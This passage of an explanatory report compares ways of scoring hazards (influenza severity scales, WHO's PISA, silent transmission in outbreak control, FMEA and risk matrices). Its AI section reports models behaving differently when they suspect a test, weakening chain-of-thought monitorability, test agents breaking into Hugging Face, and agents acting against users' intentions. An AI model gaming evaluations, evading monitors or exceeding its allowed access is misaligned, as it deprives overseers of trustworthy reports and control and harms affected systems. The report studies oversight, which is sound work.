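The scales also stop at the worst influenza on record. Anything with an R0 above about 1.8 scores 5, and anything that kills more than 1% of cases scores 7. If doctors diagnosed every infection, hazard A would score 7 for clinical severity and hazard B would score 6, although A kills ten times as many people. This hardly matters for influenza planning, since CDC would presumably recommend drastic measures against either disease, but it would matter to anyone who used the scale to compare new hazards.

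CDC's planning scenarios show how the two factors combine into total harm. Qualls and colleagues give estimates for a US pandemic without countermeasures:

| Historical model | Share of population who fall ill | Case fatality ratio | US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 18% | 0.03% | 17,000 |
| 1968 | 22% | 0.05% | 35,000 |
| 1957 | 28% | 0.1% | 86,000 |
| 1918 | 30% | 1.5% | 1,400,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the share of people who fall ill less than doubles, while fatality rises 50-fold. Almost all of the difference in deaths therefore comes from harm per case. CDC uses the label "severe pandemic" to refer to total harm, and applies it to the 1957 scenario even though it puts that scenario's clinical severity in the same range as ordinary seasonal influenza.

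### WHO's framework

Pung and Lee noted that countries assessed severity in different ways in 2009, which made them hard to compare. WHO responded with the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment, or PISA. The second edition of its guide, *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)* (2024), describes four steps: choose measures for each indicator, set thresholds from past data, interpret the current figures, and report the result.

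The FluWatch Team (2023) set Canada's thresholds for seriousness in *Establishing Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA) parameters and thresholds for Canada's FluWatch* by calculating the ratio of deaths to hospital admissions in five past seasons. A season counts as moderate if its ratio is at or above the average, high if it is at least one standard deviation above the average, and extraordinary if it is at least three above, which is about 13 or more deaths per 100 admissions.

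A PISA rating is relative to a country's own recent past. "Extraordinary" means unusual for Canada, so another country could give the same figures a lower rating. The US framework instead uses fixed scales that cover pandemics back to 1918.

Of the first edition's three indicators, "impact" mixed two different things. It covered effects on society, such as excess deaths, as well as the load on health care, according to *Establishing a COVID‐19 pandemic severity assessment surveillance system in Ireland*. The second edition divides it in two:

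| Second edition | First edition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Transmissibility | Transmissibility | Spread |
| Seriousness of disease | Seriousness of disease | Harm per case |
| Morbidity and mortality | Part of impact | Total illness and death |
| Impact on health care capacity | Part of impact | How well hospitals and clinics cope |

COVID-19 prompted the change. *Assessment of Influenza Severity in Bhutan* (Dorji, Dorji and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group that reviewed how the framework had performed during that pandemic. According to PAHO's *PISA* page, WHO staff told a seminar that one lesson was the need to monitor the capacity of health systems. For example, 300 new influenza patients in a week are the same amount of illness in a city with 1,000 free hospital beds as in a city with 200, but only the second city runs out of beds.

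Some places still lack the data for a full assessment. The FluWatch Team had no figures for any of the suggested measures of health care capacity, and Dorji and colleagues rated Bhutan only on transmissibility and on morbidity and mortality.

Measuring seriousness separately from total harm has already proved useful in Canada. In the 2022–23 season, weekly hospital admissions for influenza reached the "extraordinary" level, but seriousness was low when measured by the share of admitted patients who needed intensive care, and moderate by the share who died.

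### Severity without a case to count

A new technology has no record of past harm to measure, so assessors usually describe the worst outcome they consider plausible and rate that. Pandemic planners do something similar for viruses that have not yet appeared.

*Assessment of human influenza pandemic scenarios in Europe* (Napoli, Fabiani and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 83 documents and chose four measures of severity: the share of people who fall ill, the share of cases who die, the share of cases admitted to hospital, and the share of those admitted who need intensive care. With four levels for each measure, there are 256 possible scenarios, all assuming no countermeasures.

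Napoli and colleagues still had to decide where each scale should end. They ended the fatality scale at 2.5%, although published figures ran up to 25%, because many of the higher figures came from high-risk groups and most values from recent pandemics were lower. For intensive care, they kept the highest published figure, 35%, as a "reasonable worst case" because they trusted the data behind it. Both decisions are defensible, but other experts could have chosen different limits. Hazard A, at 10%, would be above the top of the fatality scale.

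A technology's severity score therefore depends on the scenario being scored, even for hazard C. The poison reaches 1,000 people in the release described so far, but the same poison released on a crowded day might reach 5,000 and kill 2,500.

This is more obvious with AI systems because people use one system for many purposes. Hospitals might use a model to check prescriptions, for example. In one scenario, it misses a dangerous dose and a patient dies. In another, a faulty update causes the same mistake in 1,000 hospitals before anyone notices, and 100 patients die. In a third, a criminal uses the model to write software that shuts hospitals down. Calling the model itself "high severity" would only mean that at least one scenario somebody thought of was bad enough to get that rating.

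This method has two weaknesses. A scenario nobody imagines adds nothing to the score. The word "plausible" also brings likelihood back into a rating that is supposed to cover only harm. An assessor who considers the third scenario far-fetched will give the model a lower severity score than one who doesn't, even if they agree about how much damage it would do. Publishing the scenario next to the score at least lets readers see whether they disagree about likelihood or about harm.

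The distinction between harm per case and total harm still applies to an AI system, where each case is a use of the system rather than an infection. If a model answers a billion questions a week and one answer in ten million leads to a death, it causes 100 deaths a week, even though nearly every user would consider it harmless.

### Harms that a death count misses

Death counts are a convenient measure because most countries record deaths, but they give every death equal weight, whatever the victim's age. The 2009 influenza pandemic killed about 12,000 Americans, fewer than many ordinary influenza seasons. Their average age was 43, compared with about 76 for typical influenza deaths, according to Qualls and colleagues. Americans can expect to live roughly another 37 years at age 43 and another 11 at 76. By that rough measure, the pandemic took as many years of life as 40,000 typical influenza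 deaths.

Reed and colleagues criticised measuring severity by fatality alone, partly because it leaves out absence from work and demand on hospitals, which can be heavy when a mild disease infects many people at once. A score that counted only deaths would leave out even more of the damage done by computer worms. WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of systems, but it would score at or near zero.

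Assessors can also count money, but then they need a way to compare it with lives. The AI survey that Axios cited set its threshold for a catastrophe at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which equates one death with $100,000. US regulators generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, $100 billion would equal fewer than 10,000 deaths, so a purely economic disaster could pass the survey's threshold much more easily than a deadly one.

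Irreversible loss is harder to score because its size depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. Suppose one accident kills 1,000 people within a day, while another contaminates a water supply and kills 100 people a year. After one year, the first accident has killed ten times as many people as the second. After 50 years, the second has killed 5,000, unless someone has found a way to clean the water. The chemical test described earlier avoids this problem by making irreversibility a separate factor, but most severity scales leave it out. An assessor using one of those scales has to choose a time horizon, and a short one will make permanent damage look small.

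## How detectability is measured

In an epidemic, health workers can isolate only the patients they recognise, so detectability depends on how far a disease spreads before anyone can recognise it. Hazard A quickly produces noticeable signs, while hazard B often produces none. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) expressed this difference as a number in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*.

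### The silent share of transmission

Fraser and colleagues wanted to know why simple measures had contained SARS in 2003, and whether the same measures would contain other diseases. Their model describes an infected person with two curves, both of which depend on τ (tau), the time since infection. β(τ) is how infectious the person is, and S(τ) is the chance that the person has no symptoms yet. Adding up the infectiousness over the whole infection gives R0:

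R0 = ∫ β(τ) dτ

The silent transmission share, θ (theta), is the part of that total that comes from people without symptoms:

θ = ∫ β(τ) S(τ) dτ / R0

θ is the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms at the time, whether they fall ill later or never do. If θ is 0.45, such people cause 45 of every 100 infections. A disease could leave half the people it infects without symptoms and still have a low θ, as long as those people were barely infectious.

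Now suppose that health workers isolate patients as soon as symptoms appear. Without isolation, each case causes R0 × θ infections silently and R0 × (1 − θ) infections after symptoms appear. Isolation does nothing about the silent ones and prevents a share ε (epsilon) of the others. This ε is the effectiveness of isolation, which can mean either the share of patients whom health workers isolate or how much isolation reduces each patient's infectiousness. The reproduction number falls to:

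R = R0 × [1 − ε(1 − θ)]

When isolation is perfect, ε is 1 and the formula simplifies to R0 × θ, so R falls below 1 only if θ is below 1/R0. Otherwise, each patient infects at least one other person, on average, before symptoms appear, and more beds and stricter rules can't prevent those infections.

### Hazards A and B under isolation

Hazards A and B both have an R0 of 3, so perfect isolation would stop either one if its θ were below 33%. If isolation is only 90% effective, the limit falls to about 26%. Suppose that θ is 10% for A and 45% for B, and that health workers' isolation is 90% effective.

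| Average infections caused by one case | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Without symptoms | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| With symptoms, before any isolation | 2.70 | 1.65 |
| With symptoms, after 90% effective isolation | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total under isolation (R) | 0.57 | 1.52 |

A dies out. The first 100 cases infect 57 people, who infect about 32 more, and so on. The total is 100 / (1 − 0.57), or about 233 cases, about 23 of them fatal.

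B keeps growing, though more slowly than before. With an R of about 1.5, the final-size equation gives an outbreak that infects about 59% of the town of one million and kills about 5,900 people. With isolation, B kills about 250 times as many people as A, whereas A killed ten times as many as B when there was no response.

Isolating every patient with symptoms would not stop B either, since R would still be 1.35 and about 47% of the town would catch the disease. The estimate of 5,900 deaths is optimistic, because health workers would have to keep isolation 90% effective through hundreds of thousands of infections.

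A's good result depends heavily on ε. If isolation were 75% effective, R would be 0.975, and 100 first cases would lead to about 4,000 cases and 400 deaths before the outbreak ended. If isolation were less than about 74% effective, A would not die out.

Contact tracing can reach some of the silent cases. Health workers ask each patient whom they have met and quarantine those people before they show symptoms. Fraser and colleagues simulated this and found that tracing could cut transmission further, by up to a factor of four, when isolation was more than 90% effective. B would need a further cut of only about a third. But the simulations assumed that health workers trace every contact of an isolated patient immediately. Tracing also works less well when isolation is patchy, because health workers usually don't trace the contacts of patients who haven't been isolated.

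### Estimates for four diseases

Fraser and colleagues used published studies to estimate R0 and θ for four viral diseases. The fourth column shows the value θ must stay below for perfect isolation to work.

| Disease | R0 | θ | Limit on θ (1/R0) | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Below 11% | 25% to 50% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 10% to 25% | Isolation with contact tracing is enough |
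| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30% to 50% | About 5% or more | Very difficult to control |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 80% | 20% or more | Isolation and tracing would have done little |

The SARS estimate is the most convincing of the four. Patients shed the most virus 5 to 10 days after they fell ill, and detailed studies of clusters had found no confirmed case of transmission by someone without symptoms. Fraser and colleagues chose assumptions that would make θ as large as possible and still got less than 11%.

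The influenza estimate is much weaker. Its upper limit for R0 comes from a 1978 outbreak in a boys' boarding school, where an infection would presumably spread faster than in a town. With the R0 of 1.4 measured in the 2009 pandemic and a θ of 50%, isolation would have to be only about 60% effective by the formula. In practice, isolating people quickly may be the greater difficulty. Influenza has an incubation period of about two days and an infectious period of three or four, so a sick employee who finishes the working day has used up much of the time in which isolation could help.

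For HIV, "isolation" means that people stop the behaviour that passes on the virus, and "symptoms" means AIDS, which takes years to develop. An HIV test finds the infection much sooner. For smallpox, the estimate in the table uses the rash as the first symptom, but a fever comes earlier, so θ would be lower if patients isolated themselves when the fever began.

Health workers can estimate θ from the first few hundred cases of an outbreak. They trace who infected whom and count the infections that came from someone without symptoms. If 90 of 200 infections came from such people, θ is about 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 52%. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because infections whose source can't be identified are more likely than most to have come from someone without symptoms.

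### Tests, delays and public behaviour

θ looks like a fixed trait of a virus, but it partly depends on the response. Fraser and colleagues assumed that isolation starts as soon as symptoms do. In Hong Kong, SARS patients still took at least two days to reach hospital late in the epidemic, and longer at the start. To allow for such delays, they redefined θ as the share of transmission that happens before isolation. Delays always raise it. Tests that find people before they feel ill lower it.

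The table below uses this wider definition, with isolation still 90% effective, 100 first cases and the same town. The values of θ for slow isolation and routine testing are invented.

| Invented case | Share of transmission before isolation | R | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, isolated as soon as symptoms appear | 10% | 0.57 | 23 |
| A, isolated several days late | 30% | 1.11 | 19,000 |
| B, no testing | 45% | 1.52 | 5,900 |
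| B, routine testing of people who feel well | 20% | 0.84 | 6 |

Late isolation raises A's death toll from 23 to about 19,000, and routine testing makes B almost harmless. Two countries could therefore give the same virus very different detectability scores and both be right.

Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, that rapid antigen tests are usually cheaper and faster than laboratory PCR tests but miss more infections. A more sensitive test is of limited use if the result arrives after the patient has infected others.

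Visible symptoms may also fail to identify a disease. A cough in January could come from any of several viruses, so an outbreak is harder to spot if it starts when similar illnesses are common. Severe or unusual symptoms make an outbreak easier to spot because they lead people to see doctors and attract public attention. They also give everyone a stronger reason to follow the rules. Severity and detectability are therefore not independent, and mildness can make a disease harder to control. Financial support also affects compliance, since people who lose pay in quarantine have a reason to avoid it.

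Thompson and colleagues call R0 and θ a useful rule of thumb, and the two numbers do seem to explain a good deal. SARS killed around 800 people before health authorities contained it, while COVID-19 has killed millions and its virus still circulates. According to the review, silent transmission is a key reason for the difference. But R0 and θ leave out the generation time, which determines how quickly contact tracers have to work, and the tendency of a few people to cause most of the infections. A response can also fail simply because cases outnumber tracers or isolation rooms.

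The answer also depends on what "under control" means. Thompson and colleagues give three definitions: no transmission in an area, an R below 1, or few enough severe cases for the health system to manage. Hazard B under isolation doesn't meet the first two. It might meet the third, because a slower outbreak sends fewer people to hospital at the same time.

Measuring θ in the middle of an outbreak can be misleading. Isolation prevents transmission from people with symptoms, so a larger share of the remaining transmission is silent. For A under 90% effective isolation, 0.30 of the remaining 0.57 infections per case are silent, so contact tracers would measure a θ of 53%. That is higher than B's natural 45%, even though A is dying out. A rising θ can therefore mean that isolation is working, and comparing two diseases requires knowing what response was in place when each figure was measured.

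### Forecasts from visible cases

Silent infections also make it harder to predict whether an outbreak will become large. In a simple model, when *I* people are infected and R0 is above 1, the chance of a major outbreak is approximately:

chance ≈ 1 − (1/R0)^I

Suppose that R0 is 1.5 and a doctor sees one patient. The chance of a major outbreak is 33% if nobody else is infected and 80% if three others are infected without symptoms, but the doctor sees only the one patient in either case.

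Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2016), in *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics*, used a model of Ebola based on a 2000 outbreak in Uganda to test how much forecasts suffer when infected people don't have symptoms yet. They stopped each simulated outbreak at the fourth death and estimated the chance of a major outbreak from the symptoms and deaths alone. They compared this estimate with the true chance, which depended on how many people were infected, with or without symptoms. When the estimate was between 50% and 60%, the true chance could be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

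Those simulations had perfect records of symptoms and exact values for how the disease spreads, so better statistics would not have removed the error. Testing people without symptoms did reduce it, but random testing had to cover a large share of the population. Contact tracing would help health workers choose whom to test. Low detectability also makes the rest of a threat profile less certain, because estimates of spread and severity depend on counting infections.

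### What can go unseen in an AI system

With a virus, the main thing to detect is who is infected, but with an AI system at least three things can go undetected: a dangerous ability before release, harmful conduct during use, and the cause of the harm afterwards. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, divides oversight in much the same way, into auditing, monitoring and investigating. A single detectability score would have to combine all three, even though an AI system can be easy to audit and hard to investigate, or the reverse.

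The institute found that existing methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on properties that may not last. The full study, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on published research and 25 interviews with experts. The experts disagreed about some basic points, including whether watching a system's actions would be enough to prevent harm. AISI also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked.

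### Dangerous abilities before release

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test before release, it has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions or tools, or run too few trials. A model that fails all ten trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a rate above 1%. Even at a 1% rate, a thousand attempts by users would produce about ten successes on average.

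Measurement is also difficult because a model may behave differently in a test than in use. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can tell the two apart and change their behaviour accordingly. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reported OpenAI's figures for six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real-use sessions OpenAI examined. These figures exclude any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

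### Harmful conduct in use

Once a system is in use, the relevant trait is its monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the monitor reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them.

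Measuring such a monitor's performance takes at least two numbers: the share of harmful acts it catches and the share of harmless acts it flags by mistake. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, so the people who check the alarms may stop paying attention. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but also miss more harmful tasks.

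The share of cases a monitor catches is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the cases it missed. When the UK AI Security Institute searched for cheating in its own evaluations, it checked its monitor against examples that staff had identified by hand, but it still described its results as lower-bound estimates. The 2009 counts of confirmed influenza were also lower bounds.

Much of the research concerns the reasoning that models write before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading this text for signs of intent to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and might be fragile. The evidence looked fairly reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their written reasoning contained.

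More recent results are less favourable. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it called its measures imperfect proxies. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

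A model can become harder to monitor while its behaviour improves, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) pointed out. Suppose one model does something harmful in 100 of a million tasks, and monitors catch 90% of those cases. Its successor does so in only 50, but monitors catch 60%. The number of harmful cases halves, but the number that go undetected doubles from 10 to 20. An assessor who rated only conduct would record an improvement.

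None of this monitoring covers an open-weight model that someone runs on a private computer, unless that person installs a monitor. Without one, the model's detectability depends on whether its victims notice anything.

The speed of detection matters as well as its reliability. The closest equivalent of θ for an AI system would be the share of harm done before anyone notices. Suppose a faulty update to a hospital's prescription checker harms 5 patients a day, and staff need one day to fix it once they know. If they notice after 20 days, 100 of the 105 injuries happen before they notice. Noticing after one day would reduce the total to 10 injuries, 5 of them before staff notice.

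An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why noticing and responding need separate measurements. In July, the company disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. The agents carried out much of the break-in within 13 hours, so once it had begun, a response that took days would have come too late.

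The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported instead that the agents had operated for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. The two accounts may be compatible, if staff saw the first signs in May but did not understand how far the activity went. OpenAI's own report is better evidence of when the company first noticed something, especially since the answer does not flatter it. In the epidemic model, this case would be a patient whose symptoms someone noticed but who was not isolated.

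### The cause of harm afterwards

People can notice harm immediately and still not know why it happened. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted to know what happened, including which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards. It also wanted to know why, and in particular whether investigators can trace the behaviour to something in the model's training.

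The second set requires much more access. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which developers normally keep to themselves. Detectability therefore depends as much on the company as on the model, because a developer could make the same system easier to investigate by keeping better records and letting more people see them.

METR's investigation of the incident fell well short of that. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI limited it to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR still produced a 91-page report, but its chief scientist said the AI tools used in the analysis had been "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.

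METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. That number can't be converted to a rate because it comes without a count of the tasks the agents performed. It is probably also too low, since reporting such incidents was still voluntary for companies in the United States.

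## How three scores become one rating

A team with fifty hazards and enough money to deal with five has to rank them, and three separate scores per hazard don't provide a ranking. The usual solution is to multiply the scores, as engineers have long done in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure for reviewing the ways a part can fail.

In the traditional version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. The detection score runs the opposite way from what its name suggests, so a 10 means that a fault will almost certainly reach the customer unnoticed. The product of the scores is the risk priority number (RPN):

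RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The lowest possible RPN is 1 and the highest is 1,000. The team starts with the failures that have the highest numbers.

### Ties and gaps

Suppose a weak brake line could kill the driver but seldom fails, and inspectors catch most of the bad ones. It scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. A squeaking seat scores 3 × 4 × 5, which is also 60. There are 24 combinations of scores that give an RPN of 60.

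Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance* (2020) gives an example of the same problem at a higher RPN. One failure scores 10, 8 and 3, and another scores 3, 8 and 10, so both have an RPN of 240. Inspectors catch most cases of the first failure, but the few they miss can kill a customer. Most cases of the second reach customers but only annoy them.

The possible RPNs are also unevenly spaced. The 1,000 combinations of scores give only 120 different products, and none falls between 900 and 1,000. Lowering a detection score from 10 to 9 reduces the RPN by a tenth, while lowering it from 2 to 1 halves it. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that such drops can happen when the real value was close to the border between two levels and has barely changed. A team that needs to get an RPN below a target can therefore gain most by arguing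 about a score that is already low.

### Why the order can reverse

FMEA scores are ordinal, meaning they give only a rank order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats it as twice as bad anyway, and this can change which hazard ranks highest.

Two hazards, D and E, are rated from 1 to 3 on each factor. D scores 2, 2 and 2, and E scores 1, 3 and 3. Changing the level labels from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 4 and 5 preserves their order, so the new labels contain exactly the same information.

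| Labels for the three levels | Product for D | Product for E | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 | E |
| 1, 4, 5 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 1 × 5 × 5 = 25 | D |

The ratings cannot show which answer is right, because that depends on how far apart the levels are.

If one hazard scores at least as high as another on every factor, and higher on at least one, relabelling the scales can't reverse their order. But ranking such a pair doesn't require multiplication. With three ten-point scales, only about a third of all pairs of different score combinations are like this. For the other two thirds, which product is higher depends on how each scale is labelled.

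The three invented hazards show how large the effect can be. In this table, "stealth" is low detectability, and severity means harm per case.

| Hazard | Spread | Severity | Stealth | Product | Product using the death rate (in %) for severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 50 |

Replacing the severity scores with the death rates of 10%, 1% and 50% reverses the ranking. Neither ranking matches the order by deaths in the town of one million, which was A, B, C with no response and B, C, A with 90% effective isolation. C is especially hard to score because the poison cannot spread at all. A spread score of 1 doesn't show this, but a score of 0 would make the product zero however many people C killed.

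### Priority tables

In 2019, the American and German motor industries published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN, the product of the three scores, with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its combination of scores in a table to find whether the priority is high, medium or low. High means that the team must identify a suitable action or improve its controls, and medium means that it should, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number Scores?*

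The tables give most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. Engineers had already been working around the RPN to prioritize severe failures. Quality Digest explains that the older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its RPN.

A table also avoids the relabelling problem, because each combination of levels would keep its priority even if engineers renamed the levels. Somebody still has to decide what goes in each cell, and other experts might decide differently, but they can at least see the decision and argue about it. However, a table gives a coarser result, so it doesn't help a team with forty high-priority failures rank them.

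Krisper also objects that a good detection score can greatly lower the RPN without making the hazard any less severe. This is true of harm per case but less convincing for total harm, since an inspector who catches a bad brake line prevents an accident, and health workers who recognise a patient early can prevent further infections. Detection belongs in the rating if somebody can act on it in time.

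### Adding scores instead

Another three-factor scheme, in the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, adds scores for severity, exposure (how often, or for how long, people are in the dangerous situation) and controllability. A total of 6 or less requires only ordinary quality management. Totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to four increasingly strict safety levels.

Adding the scores can be reasonable if the scales are logarithmic, as Krisper says these are. If each step on every scale is a tenfold increase, a hazard that goes up one step in severity and down one in exposure keeps the same risk and the same total. The argument fails if a step is a tenfold increase on one scale and only a doubling on another.

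Krisper says that moving a borderline case from the strictest level to the one below can halve the work of developing the product, which gives manufacturers a financial motive to choose lower scores. They also have the opportunity, because assessors can measure exposure by frequency or by duration, and switching between them can change the score completely.

A similar problem affects a newer scheme for viruses. *In silico prediction of pathogen's pandemic potential* (Jones, Beitelshees and colleagues, 2024) proposed a weighted sum of 14 traits. The main route of transmission and the presence of transmission without symptoms each have a weight of 11%, but the route has a five-point scale and transmission without symptoms has a three-point scale. Going from the bottom to the top of the scale therefore adds 0.44 to the total for the route and only 0.22 for transmission without symptoms, which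 makes the route twice as influential despite the equal weights.

Jones and colleagues also multiply each score by the assessor's confidence in the data. A trait that scores 3 with 50% confidence counts as 1.5. As a result, a poorly understood virus gets a lower rating than an identical virus that scientists have studied well. Reporting the score and the confidence separately would be safer, because a lack of data isn't evidence that a virus is harmless.

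### Cox's criticisms of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with frequency on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a risk rating, often shown as green, yellow or red. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox is its best-known critic. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, made four main criticisms:

- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.
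- It can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.
- Its categories are a poor basis for dividing up a budget, because the best use of money depends on how much risk each measure would remove.
- Different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, since they have to interpret the categories for themselves.

Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples of a wrong rating. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks would arguably count as very frequent, but the ten-pound leak gets a higher severity rating and so a higher risk rating. Yet the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

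Such errors become systematic when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's demonstration of this, which uses a matrix with two levels per side. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that the two always add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 as a low risk because it is low on both, but its actual risk, frequency times severity, is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 is rated a medium risk because it is high on frequency, but its actual risk is only 0.065. In this example, every medium risk is smaller than every low risk, so ranking the hazards at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

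Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common because safety work has made the worst accidents rare. They tested it on 12 infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. Even so, the matrix put the infections in the right order, with every medium risk larger than every low one. However, the largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest.

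Wrong ratings appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added four artificial infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these received a medium rating with risk values of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real infection with an estimated risk of 10 received a low one. That is fairly weak evidence that the problem is serious in practice. It also depends on the researchers' own judgement that each severity level is ten times as bad as the one below.

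### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts of terrorism often multiply three factors directly:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. The first two can be real probabilities and the third an amount of money, so the formula can avoid the problem with ordinal scores. But Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations between its factors.

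Suppose guards watch a depot half the time. A break-in would succeed 10% of the time when they are there and 90% of the time when they are away, so the average vulnerability is 50%. With a 10% chance of an attack each year and $10 million of possible damage, the formula gives an expected loss of $500,000. A similar depot with a constant vulnerability of 70% has an expected loss of $700,000, so the formula ranks it as the greater risk. That ranking is wrong if thieves watch the first depot and come when the guards are away, because its expected loss is then $900,000.

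Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities for terrorist attacks, and a heated exchange followed. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argued that analysts cannot account for what attackers know if the attackers know more than the analysts do. Attackers can also make a forecast wrong by finding out which targets the defenders consider unlikely and choosing those. Cox instead proposes modelling the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that does best against that response.

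Ezell complained that Brown and Cox's small invented examples did not show that their methods would work for a full national assessment. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both points seem right. The counterexamples show that the formula can give a wrong ranking, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the alternatives would do better with real data.

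The US National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break risk into parts. But it concluded that multiplying them is not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk, because the three factors are not independent.

### Whether a rough ranking is better than none

Defenders of matrices and scores usually argue that people have to set priorities somehow. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) argues that matrices help keep a workshop on track and draw attention to the biggest risks, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning matrices altogether, provided that the results inform decisions rather than determine them.

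This is a good defence of the discussion, but it doesn't show that the ranking is any good. Cox noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. They also may not be the clearest way to present a risk. *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, which reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, found that matrices were not always better than plain text. Labels that showed the uneven spacing of the levels helped people understand the matrices.

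Cox's example with negative correlation also shows that a rough ranking can be worse than none. A rough ranking is probably safest when the hazards differ enormously, or when the same hazards tend to score high on every factor. It is least reliable for choosing between a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance, and people often want a matrix for that kind of choice.

Krisper would replace scores with numerical ranges. For a new hazard, an assessor might estimate that it would reach between 1,000 and 100,000 people and kill between 1% and 10% of them. The death toll would then be between 10 and 10,000. This range is uncomfortably wide and still depends on judgement, but a severity score of 3 would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

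### Factors that depend on each other

The factors in a pathogen's profile also affect one another. Severe illness makes a disease easier to notice and can keep patients at home, where they meet fewer people.

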